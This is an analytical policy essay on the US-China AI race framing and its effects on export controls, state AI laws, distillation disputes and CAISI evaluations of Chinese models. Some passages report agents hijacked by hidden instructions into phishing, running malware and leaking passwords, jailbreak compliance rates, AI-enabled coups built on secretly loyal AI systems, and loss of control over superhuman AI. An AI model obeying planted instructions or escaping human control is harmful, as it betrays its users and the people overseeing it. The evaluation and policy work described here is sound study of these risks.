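A government's conduct today is only a rough guide to what it would do with AI far more capable than people. Aschenbrenner feared that the Chinese government could use such AI to make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues call this fear reasonable because superintelligence would give its owner so much power to coerce and manipulate.

The better argument for preferring an American lead is that Americans can correct their government's mistakes. Voters can replace the government every few years, judges can overrule it, and journalists can publish what it hides. If superhuman AI preserves whatever institutions exist when it arrives, it is better to start with institutions that let people find and fix mistakes. This argument does not require American leaders to be kinder than Chinese ones.

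Someone who distrusts both governments can answer that the same AI could remove those checks. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group might seize power even in an established democracy. The group could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only the leader, build secret loyalties into systems that others rely on, or keep the most capable models for itself. An election four years later would not help if the winner could not take office. Presidents and party secretaries have both spent their careers acquiring power, and neither can be counted on to give it up.

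This reply shows that an American lead could end in tyranny, but not that it is as likely to as a Chinese lead. An American president would first have to defeat courts, states and an opposition that could still organise, whereas a Chinese leader would not. This is an advantage of an American lead as long as those institutions remain strong. It is also a reason to protect them before the technology arrives, which a longer lead over China would not do by itself.

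Companies in both countries would probably build such systems within months of each other, so the choice is also less stark than "America or China", and chip controls mostly affect how long the gap is. If Dan Wang is right that an American lead would not be decisive, a Chinese lead might not be either.

It is also unclear what Beijing would do with a lead. *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that Aschenbrenner simply modelled China on the Soviet Union. Its author, who claims no special expertise, thinks Beijing cares mainly about its own security and about territory such as Taiwan. A government with those aims could still do terrible harm, but more to its own citizens and neighbours than to the rest of the world.

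People disagree about which government would be more likely to keep control of its AI. Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's leaders, expects the Communist Party to watch AI developers closely because it fears losing power. But the Center for a New American Security, a think tank quoted in the *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture* discussion, argues that an AI catastrophe is especially likely to start in China, citing the party's record of mishandling crises and censoring news of accidents. An engineer in China who found a dangerous fault could report it upwards but might be punished for making it public.

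The think tank adds that countries which see themselves as slightly behind have historically taken the greatest risks to catch up. This is awkward for supporters of chip controls, who want to keep China behind. They would have to hope that a long enough lead discourages China from trying to catch up, or that Chinese developers with few chips cannot build anything dangerous.

If nobody can control superhuman AI, the nationality of its builder hardly matters. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with such a system might put itself above all other states, but an AI that escaped control could put itself above that state too. Suppose, for example, that someone assigns a value of 10 to superhuman AI under American control, 4 to superhuman AI under Chinese control, and 0 to a loss of control. If control is certain, an American victory is better by 6. If there is a 50% chance of losing control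 whoever wins, the difference is 3, and at 90% it is 0.6.

Racing can then be a mistake even for someone who strongly prefers America. In a hypothetical case, racing guarantees an American victory but leaves a 60% chance of losing control of AI. A joint slowdown cuts that chance to 20% but gives each country an even chance of winning.

- Racing is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4.
- Slowing down is worth 0.8 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4) = 5.6.

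In this invented example, racing comes out ahead only if Chinese control is worth less than 0, meaning it would be worse than losing control of AI. Some people believe it would be. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, compare this view to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials who hold it might accept a double-digit risk of losing control. Much of the disagreement about China among people who fear AI is over whether Chinese control would be worse than losing control. With other numbers, the example would give a different answer, and if one country were much more likely to keep control, which country led would matter for that reason.

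### What would settle these disputes

Beijing's aims would be clearer if China had plenty of chips. The case that it is racing would be strong if it then gathered them in one secret project, closed its best models and put officials in charge of training, whereas spreading the chips among factories and hospitals would show that the sceptics were right. For now, the best sign is where the newest Huawei chips go, which analysts can partly track by satellite.

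Better measurement would do more than further argument to establish China's position. Independent testers could run the same unpublished tests on the best American and Chinese models, including unreleased ones, and cloud providers could report how much computing power Chinese customers rent. If the curbs of November 2026 work as their supporters expect, the tests should show the gap between the two countries' models growing during 2027.

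Researchers could study the effect on repression by comparing countries that bought Chinese surveillance systems with similar countries whose deals fell through for unrelated reasons. They could also check whether Chinese police forces shrink as their software improves, as they should if Amodei's argument is right. The Pentagon could settle much of the dispute over Minab by publishing what Maven recommended, how old the intelligence was and how long an officer spent checking the target.

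No experiment can show in advance how either government would use superhuman AI. Alignment research can still reduce part of the uncertainty about whether a Chinese lead would be worse, because the winner's nationality matters less if people are unlikely to keep control of the AI. Each government could also show now that others can stop its leader from misusing AI, by giving courts, legislators or outside inspectors the power to do so and then obeying them.

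## Whether the framing has changed laws and regulation

Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer about an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." If she is right, the framing has a large effect on the law. Speeches alone can't show that, because a legislator who mentions China might have voted the same way without the framing.

A better test is to ask what would have happened without the framing. The framing was decisive if the outcome would almost certainly have been different, helpful if it made the outcome more likely or changed the details, and ornamental if the same people would have done the same thing without it.

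In one fairly clear case, the China framing served only to justify a decision already made. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks later said the model proved Trump right, because the order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". But the Republican Party had already promised to repeal the order in its 2024 platform, on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas.

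### Two studies of the argument

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the transcripts statement by statement, looking for assumptions that industry witnesses introduced and senators took up. She found three: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and a set of ideas she calls AI nationalism.

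She uses "AI nationalism" to mean much more than fear of China. The term covers the beliefs that American companies promote the country's values, that the American way to regulate is to leave markets mostly alone, and that nations inevitably compete for dominance. She also includes a senator's remark that AI is a form of expression. Some of her examples do concern China. Senator Chris Coons said that Beijing wanted its AI to reinforce the Communist Party's core values, and asked how to promote AI that strengthens democracy. This is almost exactly the free-world framing, but he did not use it there to oppose regulation. Rijul Gupta, the head of a company called DeepMedia, warned the senators against copying China's rules but also said that "something needs to be done".

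Leach thinks these ideas close off criticism and make stricter rules look impossible or un-American. Her evidence documents what people said better than it shows what changed as a result. She illustrates each theme with quotations but does not count how often it came up, and she does not trace the arguments into later bills. She also says that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but her own list has 21 witnesses, eight classed simply as technology industry and five more as having past or partial ties to it. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, said he did not expect a pause in AI development and blamed a "gold rush" among developers, a reason that does not depend on China.

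Congress passed no general AI law in those two years, but this is weak evidence of the framing's influence. Congress has also failed for many years to pass a general privacy law, mainly because members disagree about whether it should override state laws and let individuals sue.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, who teaches at Peking University, examines the argument itself. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the claim that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He says it rests on three assumptions:

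1. A lead won by moving fast will last.
2. Rules slow innovation a great deal.
3. The extra speed does more for national security than the oversight would have done.

He accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race, but rejects all three. Against the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. But a gap of a few per cent can take months to close. Against the second, he relies largely on reviews of environmental regulation, which have found that it has small effects on competitiveness. AI companies may be different, but opponents of AI rules have not shown that they are. Against the third, he argues that deregulation makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier now, biological weapons easier later, and loss of control more likely eventually.

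Even if all this is right, the argument could still win votes. Abiri documents how often officials and companies use it, but his most dramatic example, a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, failed in Congress. He also notes that technology companies made similar arguments before AI, and cites a Reuters report from May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU over its rules. Companies would probably have resisted regulation even if China had no AI industry.

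### Chip export controls

The export controls of October 2022 are the easiest place to find an effect because they were aimed at China, but it is harder to tell which concern about China mattered. According to WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*, Washington had used technology restrictions since the Cold War to hold back China's military and punish human rights abuses. Several people who served under Biden also described a newer worry, which Transformer identifies as the belief that whoever first built AGI would gain irreversible dominance.

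Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told WIRED that military planners would prefer a Chinese adversary that lagged in technology whether or not a turning point in AI was coming. That reason would apply to any powerful military rival and does not depend on how China would govern a world it led. The administration imposed the controls before Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to join, knowing that American companies would lose sales. Both parties in Congress supported the controls, and Republicans wanted them to go further, as The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) recounts. The administration would therefore probably have imposed controls without any talk of a free world, though perhaps in a narrower form.

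Transformer reports that, for Biden's "high command", every move on AI was meant to keep China from getting ahead, and adds: "Nothing else matters, they said." The remark comes from an Axios column of 18 January 2025, which has "Nothing else matters, they basically said." Transformer's version omits "basically". The line is the columnists' summary of several background conversations with unnamed officials, and no official is on record as having said it. In the same paragraph, the columnists write that the officials also talked about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs.

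Biden's advisers were less extreme when they spoke under their own names. In the Axios column, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, urged Trump to work with Xi on a global framework for AI. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) recalls that Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, said in a conversation published by The Cipher Brief (2024) that the administration's first big public step on AI had probably been the blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding paper. The Axios column is fair evidence that China dominated private talk about AI at the end of Biden's term, but it does not show that officials judged every risk in terms of China.

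Trump kept the premise and changed the policy. Axios called the need to beat China to AI supremacy a rare belief that he and Biden shared. Yet after meeting Xi in October 2025, he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States (ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control office, stopped presuming that it would refuse such sales and began to review them case by case. It set several conditions:

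- **Supply:** American customers must have enough of the chip, and production for China must not take factory capacity from them.
- **Volume:** Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive, according to JD Supra. At most a third of the two markets' combined supply can therefore go to China.
- **Security:** The buyer must show that it has sufficient security procedures.
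- **Testing:** An independent laboratory in the United States must check the chips before export.

Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that sales through third countries still face a presumption of refusal and that Trump imposed a 25% duty on imports of certain similar chips. H200s are made in Taiwan and have to pass through an American laboratory, so the government presumably collects its share through the duty.

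Trump signed the duty on 14 January, hours after a House committee finished a hearing called "Winning the AI Race Against the Chinese Communist Party" (Mayer Brown, 2026). The White House would have seen no conflict between the race and its new rule, because it measured the race by market share. Its adviser Sriram Krishnan argued that selling chips to China took revenue from Huawei and slowed its progress. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) pointed out that taking a cut of Nvidia's sales fits this theory badly, because it takes money from the American side. Nvidia's chief executive still uses the race premise in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026). He told senators in December that "America must win the global AI competition", and that the world's AI infrastructure should therefore run on American technology.

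If the same premise can justify both selling a chip and refusing to sell it, something else must explain the choice. Sullivan expected Trump to keep the controls, since Trump's first administration had begun the technology restrictions. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), he attributes the change to Trump's bargaining style, which is to escalate, win a concession and then calm things down. He says Trump moved to the last stage once China pushed back hard. Nvidia's lobbying and several Trump advisers' view that AGI is not close probably also contributed. The reversal was only partial, because the new rule does not cover chips more powerful than the H200.

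The controls seem to have both slowed Chinese AI and changed it. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) measures how often developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, copied ("forked") language-model projects. Around major American policy events, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. The Chinese increase is modest, at about one extra copy per project every seven weeks, but it is about 12 times the American one. After 2022, Chinese researchers also gave relatively more attention to methods that save computing power. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 with the H800, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits.

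Jin and colleagues present these as associations. China had promoted open-source software since at least 2015, and OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the 2022 controls, which would have set off a boom in any case. Comparing the two countries controls for the boom they shared, but not for a Chinese rush to catch up. The House Select Committee on China attributes China's weaker chips, its dependence on foreign cloud computing and its lagging models to its weakness in chipmaking equipment. The controls could easily have both held China back and encouraged open-source development, since a shortage of chips holds back the largest models and makes efficient, shared ones more attractive. If so, American policy helped produce the cheap open-weight models that worry Congress today.

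### Attempts to override state AI laws

California's SB 1047 would have made developers test their most powerful models for safety before release. According to Transformer, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website which warned in 2024 that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature still passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how risky their use was. A year later he signed the lighter SB 53. Lobbying may well have made the second bill weaker than the first, but China was one of many objections to SB 1047, and Newsom gave a different one.

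In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Supporters warned that the United States would lose the AI arms race to China without it. The Senate removed the moratorium that July by 99 votes to 1. Many of the Republicans who voted to remove it are China hawks, and some of them wanted states to remain free to protect children and artists. The vote is hard to reconcile with the claim that invoking competition with China is enough to get a measure passed.

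Trump's December 2025 order bypassed Congress. A president can have the Justice Department sue states and can threaten their federal funding, but he cannot repeal a state law by himself. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month.

Companies also have a reason unrelated to China to want one national rule, because following fifty sets of state rules costs more than following one. That reason alone would have been enough for most of them, but lobbyists usually combine it with the argument about China. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race with China. Its chief executive warned that a "patchwork" of state laws would slow American innovation and let China surge ahead.

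Leading the Future, a political fund started by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, has raised over $100 million. It promises to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Professional campaigners evidently expect this argument about China to work on voters or politicians. They could be mistaken, but their spending is better evidence that it works than a senator's passing remark.

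### The distillation dispute

The House Select Committee on China tied the complaint about distillation to chip policy as early as April 2025. The committee found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had unlawfully distilled American models, and its first recommendation was to expand and better enforce export controls (HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*).

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000, or less than 1%, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Anthropic argued that its findings strengthened the case for chip controls, because distillation on this scale requires advanced chips.

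In April the White House made its accusation of industrial-scale theft. The same month the House committee published an investigation that treated chip smuggling and distillation as parts of one campaign (House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling*, 2026). A witness, Yusuf Mahmood, told the committee that Chinese companies had sometimes competed legitimately, but that their successes were increasingly due to an "illicit, state-backed campaign". In September the three security agencies issued their advisory, which China's Commerce Ministry rejected.

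Two House committees reported in November that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. This provides some of the outside confirmation that Anthropic's charge needed. The confirmation would be stronger if the agencies published enough for others to check, since they too are involved in the dispute with Beijing and may have relied on the companies' own records.

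Fraud is no worse when the culprit is Chinese. Anthropic can close a false account whoever opened it, and the law it wants against fraudulent distillation could apply to companies from any country. The framing adds two claims, that the Chinese state is behind the campaign and that chip controls are part of the remedy. There is much less public evidence of the state's role than of the fraud itself. Chip controls could hinder distillation, because Chinese developers need chips to train on the answers they collect, but they could also encourage it, because a developer short of chips has more reason to copy a model that someone else has paid to train.

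An advisory is not legally binding, and the only visible effect so far is that the issue gets more attention. If one American company had done this to another, the dispute would probably have gone to court, and the FBI and the National Security Agency would not have written about it.

### The House report on Chinese open-weight models

The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published that joint report on 20 November. When their chairmen announced the investigation in April, they criticised Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, for building on "Chinese Communist AI models" (House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). They later added DoorDash to the investigation.

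The House committees found that Airbnb adapts Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, and runs them on a US-based provider's servers. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no accusation that Airbnb, DoorDash or Cursor had broken the law. The committees acknowledge that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models.

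The two committees' arguments against Chinese models vary greatly in strength. Their April letter to Airbnb put censorship first. Chinese models do censor, but a guest asking about a refund will rarely notice. The November report gives more space to Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about the two companies' telecoms equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. A model is easier to copy, rename and hide in other products than a radio mast. But a model running on American servers does not depend on its maker for parts or updates. It could still contain faults or behaviour that normal tests miss, which is a serious reason for caution with any model of unclear origin.

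The most worrying evidence is about hacking. An American developer reported in September that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. The committees say anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars in computing costs. They also describe attacks on South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese tool running on a DeepSeek model.

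This danger comes from releasing the weights and would be the same if the developer were American, but the remedies mostly concern nationality. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open-weight models. Barring contractors from using Chinese models would not stop a criminal from downloading Zhipu's model, and a strong American alternative would give the criminal another option. The framing seems to have led the committee to ask whose models Americans should use, when a concern about hacking alone would have led it to ask whether anyone should release such models.

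The report has not led to any law in the two weeks since, and similar bills preceded it. In June 2025 leaders of the House China committee from both parties proposed barring federal agencies from using AI from foreign adversaries, and the committee's chairman spoke of a "new Cold War" (Baksh and Friedman, 2025, *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech*). The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill from September to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

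### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 Beijing proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover a company that installs a restricted model abroad, but not foreigners who use one through a website or app. The draft would also exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for future open-source exports. The Commerce Ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

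The draft is in tension with Xi's 2023 initiative, which opposes technological monopolies and coercive measures. Chinese officials can reply that it is milder than the American chip rules and does not single out one country's industry. But a licence requirement, however simple, lets the government refuse. Refusing to license the next Zhipu model would do more to limit the spread of dangerous Chinese open weights than anything the House committees propose, although the government could not recall the current model.

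American controls may have prompted the draft. Since 2022 the two governments have repeatedly responded to each other's restrictions, and China has done so by limiting exports of critical minerals and rare earths. China also has motives that don't depend on American actions, such as keeping valuable technology at home and its strongest hacking tools away from its enemies. The US government would give the same reasons for its own rules.

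### How much the framing mattered

| Case | Role of the framing | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls of 2022 | Rivalry with China was decisive. The contrast between democracy and autocracy was helpful at most | Internal papers showing whether the military case would have been enough |
| H200 sales | Ornamental, since both sides used it | Records of the trade talks and of Nvidia's lobbying |
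| Overriding state laws | Helpful to the campaign, but too weak to carry the Senate | Votes of similar legislators who did and did not see the China advertisements |
| Distillation | Helpful, by turning a commercial complaint into a security matter | An outside audit of the accounts, and Washington's response if a non-Chinese company did the same |
| Chinese open-weight models | Decisive for the choice of target, with no law yet | Whether Congress applies the same limits to equally dangerous American models |
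| China's draft controls | Probably helpful, as a response to American restrictions | Whether Beijing would drop them if Washington eased its own |

Some of this evidence will stay secret for decades, but researchers could run one useful test now. They could send many legislative staff the same AI bill with one of three briefings: one warning about China, one warning about the cost to business, and one making no argument. They could then compare the advice staff give. If the China briefing changed that advice no more than the cost briefing did, lobbyists could leave China out of their arguments with little loss of influence.

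## Whether the framing has changed research

The US government has documented one effect of competition with China on research. CAISI, the federal unit that tests AI models, started publishing evaluations of Chinese models because the Trump administration told it to in the AI Action Plan. It is much harder to establish whether the framing also shaped the results, kept researchers out of the field or steered money towards hawkish work.

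### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

The first evaluation appeared on 30 September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some of them public and some that it had built with universities and other federal agencies. It reported these results:

- **Ability:** The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more.
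- **Cost:** GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance.
- **Hijacking:** An AI agent that reads emails and documents can come across instructions that an attacker has hidden in them. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to obey. In a simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.
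- **Jailbreaking:** A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- **Party narratives:** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models.

The jailbreak test measures how easily a criminal could get help from a model, and the people at risk are the criminal's victims, wherever they live. The narrative test measures whether a model misleads its own user on subjects that matter to the party. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other. Perplexity retrained R1 to remove censorship, so its version should do better on the narrative test, but nothing in that retraining would make it refuse to write malware.

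The narrative test also counts only one government's falsehoods. An American model that repeated the US government's falsehoods would get a perfect score, so the result does not show which country's models contain more propaganda overall. CAISI could have added a matching set of American narratives, but the Action Plan did not call for one.

"Four times as many" also sounds worse than the underlying rates. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that V3.1 repeated party narratives 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2% to 3% for the American models. An English-speaking user of V3.1 therefore met these narratives about twice as often as a user of an American model, but the difference was only two or three percentage points, compared with 86 points in the jailbreak test.

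According to Lawfare, the security firm CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek and other models to write code, first with a plain request and then with added details, such as that the customer was "run by Uyghurs" or by Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. With the plain requests, DeepSeek's code was about as secure as that of Western open models. With politically sensitive details, CrowdStrike reported, DeepSeek's R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws. The firm did not claim that DeepSeek had intended this. It could be a side effect of training a model to avoid certain subjects, in which case censorship could harm users who never ask a political question.

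### The published criticisms

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, presented the results as a contest of "American vs. adversary AI". He said they showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Representative Darin LaHood cited them to support banning DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

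Hartford, who develops open models himself, calls CAISI's evaluation a "political hit piece disguised as science" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He objects that the report contains no evidence of backdoors, spyware or stolen data. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks CAISI caught DeepSeek spying, but CAISI's main security findings concern weak defences, which can hurt users even if the developer is honest. His objection works better against Lutnick. Tests of three DeepSeek models don't support Lutnick's conclusion about foreign AI in general, because a French model, for example, might have done well.

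Other critics questioned the choice of models. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) notes that CAISI did not test V3.2, which DeepSeek released that same week. CAISI could hardly have evaluated it in time, but its absence meant the results were already slightly out of date.

The omission of Grok is a bigger problem. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* notes that CAISI left out xAI's model, and Lawfare discusses Grok's political bias alongside DeepSeek's. CAISI compared DeepSeek with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which it called "U.S. reference models". Grok might have raised the American average on jailbreaks, and including it would have been the obvious way to test whether CAISI was equally interested in political distortion in American models. Leaving it out does not affect the comparison with OpenAI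 and Anthropic, but it weakens any claim about American AI as a whole.

Three of the four American models were also closed, whereas all of DeepSeek's had open weights. CAISI's summary gives a single jailbreak figure for the American models, so readers cannot tell how much of the 86-point gap reflects nationality and how much open weights. Comparing R1-0528 only with gpt-oss, the open American model, would be more informative about nationality.

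### How the evaluations changed

CAISI has since published several more evaluations of Chinese models. NIST, its parent agency, also lists an item from August 2026 on GLM-5.3, by Z.ai, the company formerly called Zhipu. The subjects of the earlier ones varied:

| Date | Model | Tests of safeguards or hijacking | Test of party narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Yes | Yes |
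| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | No | Yes |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | No |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Yes | No |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Partly, during cyber tests | No |

In CAISI's December evaluation, the narrative result depended heavily on language. Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These numbers can't be compared with the first DeepSeek results because CAISI had enlarged its set of questions. They suggest that censorship mainly affects people who write in Chinese, inside China and abroad. That fits the evidence on surveillance better than it fits the fear that Chinese models will spread the party's views around the world.

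By May 2026 CAISI was publishing results that favoured Chinese developers. In 2025 it had found an American model cheaper than DeepSeek's best, but CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI said it picked GPT-5.4 mini because no other American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's on public benchmarks without costing far more per token, and that it had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results.

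The same evaluation put V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, although DeepSeek's own figures implied two. CAISI treats models like pupils sitting an exam. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then converts each θ to a score. Each 400-point increase in the score multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so on a task where V4 Pro had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

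The result depends heavily on the choice of tests. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields, one of which, abstract reasoning, had only one benchmark. V4 Pro scored 46% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 79%, so a fifth of the weight went to one of the Chinese model's worst results. On a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, the two were only six points apart. DeepSeek also had an incentive to report tests on which it did well, and some public benchmarks may have leaked into training data. But CAISI's figure is close to the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI found, which makes political exaggeration less likely.

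In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) described a model much more robust than the DeepSeek models of 2025. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, and the most effective public jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused any of ten tasks that required building a working attack on a web browser's software, and it answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models did. The tests differ from those of 2025, so the results can't be compared directly. Still, a Chinese developer had evidently produced a model that was hard to hijack, which counts against treating weak security as a national characteristic.

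CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with the developers' extra filters on. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai might add, and acknowledged that Z.ai's own service might have given different results. This is a sensible way to measure danger, since an attacker can download GLM-5.2 but not GPT-5.5, though it doesn't work well for comparing how hard the two companies tried to prevent misuse. CAISI added that a user who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals anyway, which is equally true of American open-weight models.

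Britain's AI Security Institute joined CAISI in evaluating Kimi K3, so interest in testing Chinese models is not confined to Washington. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in one of ten attempts the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The most capable closed models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The simulated network had no defenders, but the finding would be worrying whatever country the model came from.

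The framing therefore determined what CAISI studied and strongly influenced how Lutnick presented the first results. The later methods show less sign of it. Even without any instruction about China, CAISI would probably still have tested these models, since GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out. Researchers could test how much nationality matters by checking whether CAISI publishes evaluations of comparable French or American open-weight models as quickly and in as much detail.

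### Safety research in China

Some of the research that Western writers say China lacks does exist. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which tested leading models for dangerous abilities. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, ran the biological and chemical tests. The paper cites Inspect, the British institute's testing software, which CAISI also uses. The laboratory's update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), covers five areas of risk. For cyberattacks it adds 17 difficult scenarios and a method that sets an attacking AI against a defending one to find and repair software flaws.

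Other work comes from institutions closer to the state. Researchers at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and related bodies present a set of tests for frontier risks in *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). One of these bodies has "superalignment" in its name, a word that OpenAI made popular in 2023.

In November 2026, while the House committees were attacking open-weight models, Concordia AI and Z.ai published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework accepts that developers lose control of such models on release. One person can remove the safeguards and pass the altered copy to thousands of others. Even retraining for a harmless purpose can accidentally weaken a model's refusals.

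Tse and colleagues use the Shanghai framework's "red lines", which are outcomes nobody should accept, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings. A company can release a closed model near a yellow line and rely on monitoring to catch abuse, but an open-weight developer can't rely on monitoring, so they want it to react to warning signs earlier. To judge the margin of safety, they consider where people will use the model, who might abuse it, what it can do and how well society could cope.

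The guide leaves a gap by omitting loss of control from the risks that open release makes worse. Tse and colleagues omit it because they find no substantial evidence that open release increases this risk. But they also stress that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, which would matter a great deal if researchers then discovered that the model pursued aims of its own.

Politics and business also play a part in this research. Among the benefits of openness, the guide lists spreading power beyond "a small set of powerful countries and labs", which is close to Beijing's complaint about American monopoly. Openness also benefits Z.ai, which makes open-weight models and is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Z.ai's own practice had been weaker than its guide. According to CAISI, the company published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's cyber abilities, resistance to hijacking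 or safeguards. GLM-5.2 came out five months before the guide, so the next releases will be a fairer test of whether Z.ai follows it.

This work answers the charge that Chinese researchers ignore frontier risks. It doesn't fully answer Anthropic's complaint that few Chinese developers publish safety tests, because a laboratory testing other companies' models does not replace each developer testing its own before release. Chinese and American researchers still work together. FAR.AI, an American safety organisation, held a workshop on open weights with Concordia AI in Shanghai in 2026, and Tse and colleagues thank Stephen Casper, an American researcher, for his comments.

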